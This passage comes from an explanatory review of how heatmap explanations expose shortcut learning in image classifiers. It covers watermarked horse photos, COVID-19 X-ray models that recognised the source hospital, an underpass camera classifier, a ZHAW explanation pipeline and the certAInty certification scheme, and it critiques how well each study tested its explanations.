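They found this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps from a whole class and indicates how clearly the groups separate. The Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, watermarks in upright photographs, and watermarks in wide ones. One group of the CNN's aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding without relying on the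 heatmaps. Because padding is part of preprocessing, rewriting the resizing code could have changed this classifier's predictions without any change to its weights. Anders and colleagues have since recreated the horse analysis with their open-source programs.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported CNNs that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn. The published models had typically been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Their replication used 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. A model could therefore get nearly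 every answer right by recognising the source.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. The area under the ROC curve fell from above 0.99 to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which of two datasets a model was trained on. Since 0.5 is chance, the models lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in how the hospitals defined a positive case were probably not the cause.

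This drop in performance showed that the models had learned something that doesn't carry over to other hospitals. To find out what it was, the researchers computed heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the corners of the image, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are the letters used to label left and right on an X-ray.

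DeGrave and colleagues also looked for candidate features without heatmaps, by training a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed laterality markers and altered the edges of the image. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the network had changed most of the features they used.

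The most direct evidence again came from editing the images. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another image they moved the shoulders up to the top corners. As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. The models output log odds, which are also shown as probabilities in the table.

| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after | Random edits with a larger effect |
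|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86, −0.01 | One in a million, 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00, 4.37 | 99.995%, 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved up | −11.24, −4.77 | 0.001%, 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

All three effects are far larger than chance would explain, but only one brings the probability close to changing the prediction. The model still classifies the positive image as positive after the swap, and the negative image with the raised shoulders as negative. These features strongly influenced the score but did not determine every prediction by themselves. The control improves on the horse study because any edit disturbs an image, and the random patches show how much disturbance alone can change the score.

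DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. In their experiments, networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that relies on the patient's sex will do better than chance at both. This weakens the argument that external validation makes explanations unnecessary, although in this case the external test revealed the size of the problem.

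The harm to patients was probably small. In a report by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. Janizek added that such a system can appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many images. The aeroplane padding went unnoticed for much the same reason.

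Other medical studies vary in how well they confirm a suspected shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examines chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed, so a classifier that recognises drains is of little use for new patients. Performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains, a test that needs no heatmap. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps for correct predictions marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations as well as the lungs, which the study describes as "possibly" a sign of shortcuts. The caution is justified, because Adebayo and colleagues' heatmaps marked a hospital tag even when the network ignored it. A marked wire is therefore only a reason to edit the wire out and run the model again.

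### The Helsingborg underpass

*Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a pipeline to check for shortcuts automatically. The images came from a camera in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. A small CNN assigned each image to one of four classes, without locating anyone in it. The labelled images comprised 904 of pedestrians, 904 of the empty underpass, 253 of cyclists and 180 of people walking dogs. The model classified 80 per cent of 110 daytime test images correctly.

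Borg and colleagues inspected the Grad-CAM heatmaps by eye. One night-time photograph showed a pedestrian at the far end of the tunnel, but the model classified it as a cyclist with 93 per cent confidence, and the heatmap marked the whole length of the kerb. The team checked the training images and found that many of the cyclists were far away and several of the pictures had a dark puddle along the kerb. They concluded that the model had probably mistaken the sharp night-time shadows for water.

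This is a good hypothesis, and the heatmap showed the team where to look. But they didn't test it by editing images, as the horse and COVID-19 studies did. They could have painted a puddle into daytime pictures of pedestrians and measured how much the cyclist score rose. The pedestrian in the photograph was also tiny, and the lighting was unlike anything in the training set, so the model might have failed without the puddle.

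Borg and colleagues also averaged the heatmaps over the whole test set, which makes sense for a fixed camera because the walls and the kerb are always in the same place. The average map had high values in the top right corner and on the upper part of the left wall. They found nothing in those parts of the training images that could distinguish the classes, and took this as another sign of bias in the data. The explainer could be responsible instead, as the recurring corner blob in Jia and colleagues' wafer study suggests. A removal test on the corner of the underpass images would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

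The proposed automatic check compares each heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the pedestrian, cyclist or dog walker. If the heatmap has high values only outside the box, the test fails, even if the classification is correct. In one of the team's examples, the model recognised a pedestrian with 98.9 per cent confidence while the heatmap marked other parts of the tunnel. The team had not yet built the comparison, so there are no figures for how often it would catch a faulty model or reject a sound one.

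Lapuschkin and colleagues had already calculated something similar for their two classifiers. For each image they took the pixels with positive relevance $R$ and compared the average outside the object's box with the average inside:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p}$$

Here $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of such pixels outside and inside the box. If the heatmap is faithful, a high $\mu$ means that the model relies on the surroundings. The Fisher vector model had a high value for boats, which it recognised largely by the water. The CNN also had fairly high values for chairs, sofas and dining tables, because these often appear together and each helps to predict the others. A release gate with one limit for all classes might therefore reject a model for using a dining table as evidence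 of chairs, although that use may be acceptable in some applications.

A box check has further limits in the underpass. The class "empty" has no object to draw a box around. A large box is easy to hit, so an image of a cyclist close to the camera would pass more easily than one of a cyclist at the far end. Above all, the check measures plausibility, like any overlap score. A team can use it to list images to investigate, but to block a release on it they would have to assume that Grad-CAM is faithful for this model, which nobody had tested.

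### A pipeline that renews its explanations

*MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI*, by Billeter, Denzel and colleagues, describes a working pipeline at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) that generates explanations for computer vision models whenever the code or data changes. It uses Airflow, MLflow and Oxen, and runs on the organisation's own computers because many companies don't want to send their data elsewhere.

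| Trigger | What the pipeline does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the model's code | Tests and builds the code, then runs the training and explanation jobs | Weights, scores and explanations, which MLflow stores by version |
| Somebody changes the data | Prepares the training data, selects typical examples and makes noisy copies, then retrains and evaluates the model | Explanations, and diagrams that compare the model's confidence with its accuracy |

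Billeter and colleagues call the typical examples prototypes. These are whole images that represent the dataset, unlike the prototypes in a prototype model, which are learned image parts. The pipeline explains the model's outputs on these examples, which gives developers an impression of the model's general behaviour without reading thousands of heatmaps. This can reveal a shortcut only if the examples include it. A watermark on one horse photograph in five would probably appear among 20 typical horses, but a feature that affects one image in 500 probably wouldn't.

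Billeter and colleagues claim that automated feedback loops for reliability and transparency stop inadequate models from reaching production. A page later, they acknowledge that explanation methods depend mainly on human interpretation, so an MLOps loop can't monitor them automatically. They also cite Biessmann and Refiano's experiment with faces as evidence that machine-computed scores may not be relevant to human understanding. This is hard to reconcile with their first claim. Software can compare the accuracy figure from a noise test with a limit, but an explanation that needs a human reader can stop a release only if somebody reads it first, and the paper's workflow has no such step.

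The admission goes slightly too far, because a pipeline can run a removal or randomisation test without a person and block a version that scores badly. But it can't determine whether the features in a faithful heatmap are the right ones. A pipeline could measure the Fisher vector model's dependence on the lower left corner of a photograph, but a person had to recognise the watermark there and know that watermarks have nothing to do with horses. The realistic design is therefore to have software test faithfulness on every version and a reviewer look at a selection of the heatmaps before release. Billeter and colleagues report no results from using their pipeline, such as how many versions it stopped or how long a reviewer needed.

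### From objectives to evidence in certAInty

The same group and CertX, a certification company in Fribourg, developed a certification scheme called certAInty. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, analyses 38 regulations, standards and guidance documents and turns them into objectives for an applicant to meet, each with one or more means of compliance. An assessor can trace a legal requirement such as transparency to an objective, such as choosing suitable explanation methods, and then to the particular method and its result.

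According to Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, the scheme began with 29 transparency objectives and 100 means of compliance for them. The later version has the same number of transparency objectives but only 53 means, and they don't explain the reduction. Human oversight has 62 objectives and reliability has 36. Including the smaller categories, there are 139 objectives and 260 means in total. They also evaluated 95 technical methods but describe their scope inconsistently, assigning them in one place to transparency, reliability, safety and security, and in another to reliability alone.

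Denzel and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on a classifier for skin lesions. They trained a small CNN on ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images in nine diagnostic categories, and worked through three transparency objectives and three reliability objectives.

| Objective | Means of compliance | What the example provides |
|---|---|---|
| Define the stakeholders | Consider everyone relevant and document the choice | Physicians and the developer |
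| Define the transparency criteria | Document the scope and depth of the explanations | Local explanations for both, global ones for the developer |
| Define suitable transparency methods | Choose the methods and justify the choice | SHAP and "CAM" |
| Define performance measures | Choose the measures and justify the choice | Accuracy and cross-entropy loss |
| Verify the model within its intended operating conditions | Test it on ideal images, disturbed images and edge cases | Camera noise, changes in brightness, and both together |
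| Define measures of uncertainty | Choose the measures and justify the choice | Expected calibration error and Brier score |

To assess reliability, the group simulated each disturbance at several strengths, running 1,000 simulations per test image at each strength. Mean accuracy was 0.713 with moderate camera noise and 0.697 with strong noise. It fell to 0.675 when strong noise was combined with a strong change in brightness. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.10 with moderate noise to 0.21 with both strong disturbances. An assessor could compare these figures with a target, although the example doesn't include one.

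The paper doesn't explain its confidence intervals, and they need explaining. It reports an accuracy of 0.675 with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.35, which extends to 1.025, although accuracy can't exceed 1. With 1,000 test images, the ordinary sampling interval would be about ±0.03. The published figure probably describes the variation between images or simulations rather than the uncertainty in the mean. An assessor would need to know which before deciding whether the model had passed.

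The evidence for transparency is one SHAP map of one malignant melanoma and two activation maps. Denzel and colleagues note that a melanoma typically has an asymmetric shape, an unclear border and irregular colours, and that the Shapley values seem to agree with these signs overall. This comparison judges whether the map is plausible, and the misleading lesion-only heatmap from the four-patch example could have passed it just as easily. Pen marks are a known shortcut in skin images, as *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* mentions, so a natural test would have been to add pen marks to some of the images and measure the change in the malignancy score.

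"CAM" is also easy to misread. In most work on heatmaps, including the name Grad-CAM, it stands for class activation mapping, which marks regions of a given image. Denzel and colleagues use it for class activation maximisation, which creates a new image. The method starts from an arbitrary image $x_0$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the response of a chosen part of the network. If that part is the score for class $c$, each step is

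$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial f_c(x_t)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The result shows a pattern to which the model responds strongly. It belongs to no patient and explains no single diagnosis, which is why the group offers it to developers as a global explanation. An assessor who read "SHAP, CAM" in a certification file might well expect two kinds of heatmap.

The two activation maps, one from a properly trained model and one from a badly configured model, look different. This comparison is more informative than the melanoma map because it includes a case where the explanation should change. Still, people judged the difference by eye, and the paper doesn't describe what was wrong with the second model. If that model was also inaccurate, an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem without an activation map.

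Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues write that applicants should have explanation methods evaluated statistically as well as by human reviewers, and they list stability among the points to consider. The skin example could have included such an evaluation with little extra computation, since the group had already simulated the noise. Computing SHAP maps for 100 noisy copies of each of 200 images, with 1,000 samples per map, would take 20 million forward passes. A GPU that runs 2,000 passes a second would finish in less than three hours. The result would show how much the explanation changes when the diagnosis stays the same.

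The objectives leave room for weak evidence. An applicant who chooses Grad-CAM and writes a sensible justification has met the wording of the third transparency objective, whether or not the heatmaps are faithful. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues list four means of compliance for a similar objective in the later version. One is to document the explanation methods, and the others concern decision trees, linear regression and white-box models. Only the documentation applies to an ordinary CNN with a heatmap added afterwards.

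### Construction vehicles and the certification company

Denzel and colleagues validated the scheme on applications from industrial partners who wanted to remain anonymous, and they state that the skin example is unrelated to those applications. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues later name two real-world tests, skin-lesion classification and the detection of vehicles on construction sites. They say these show that the scheme is effective and adaptable, but they publish no accuracy figures, heatmaps or list of faults for either. More detail on the construction case would be particularly useful, because a detector outputs several objects with their positions. Each explanation therefore has to cover a single detected vehicle, and a missed vehicle has no output to explain.

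CertX contributed to the scheme, and three of its employees co-wrote the first paper. The later paper describes how a certification company would use the scheme. The objectives and means of compliance are entries in Jira, a project-management program, each with a description, a risk level, references and an approval status. The company copies this base project for a client, adapts it to the client's system and records the evidence under each entry. The company can also run the ZHAW pipeline on the client's model instead of relying on the client's own tests. Neither paper names a client that went through this process, describes a certificate that CertX issued based on it, or reports a decision in which explanation tests counted for or against a system.

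### How to measure the benefit

The ZHAW reports show that a team can connect explainers to a training pipeline, store their results by version and link them to written objectives. They don't show that the explanations improve the models that reach users, because none of them compares releases made with and without explanations. A team that adopts the whole pipeline also gets noise tests, data versioning and better records, and any of these might account for an improvement.

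A fair comparison would give two groups of reviewers the same accuracy figures and noise tests, but give only one group the explanations. Each group would assess a mixture of sound model versions and versions with a planted shortcut, without knowing which were which. The trial would measure the share of faulty versions each group stopped and the share of sound ones it blocked by mistake. If each group saw 20 faulty versions, and the group without explanations stopped 8 while the group with them stopped 14, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 59. Narrowing the interval to ±15 points would take about 80 faulty versions per group. Training that many small classifiers is affordable, so the main expense would be the reviewers' time.
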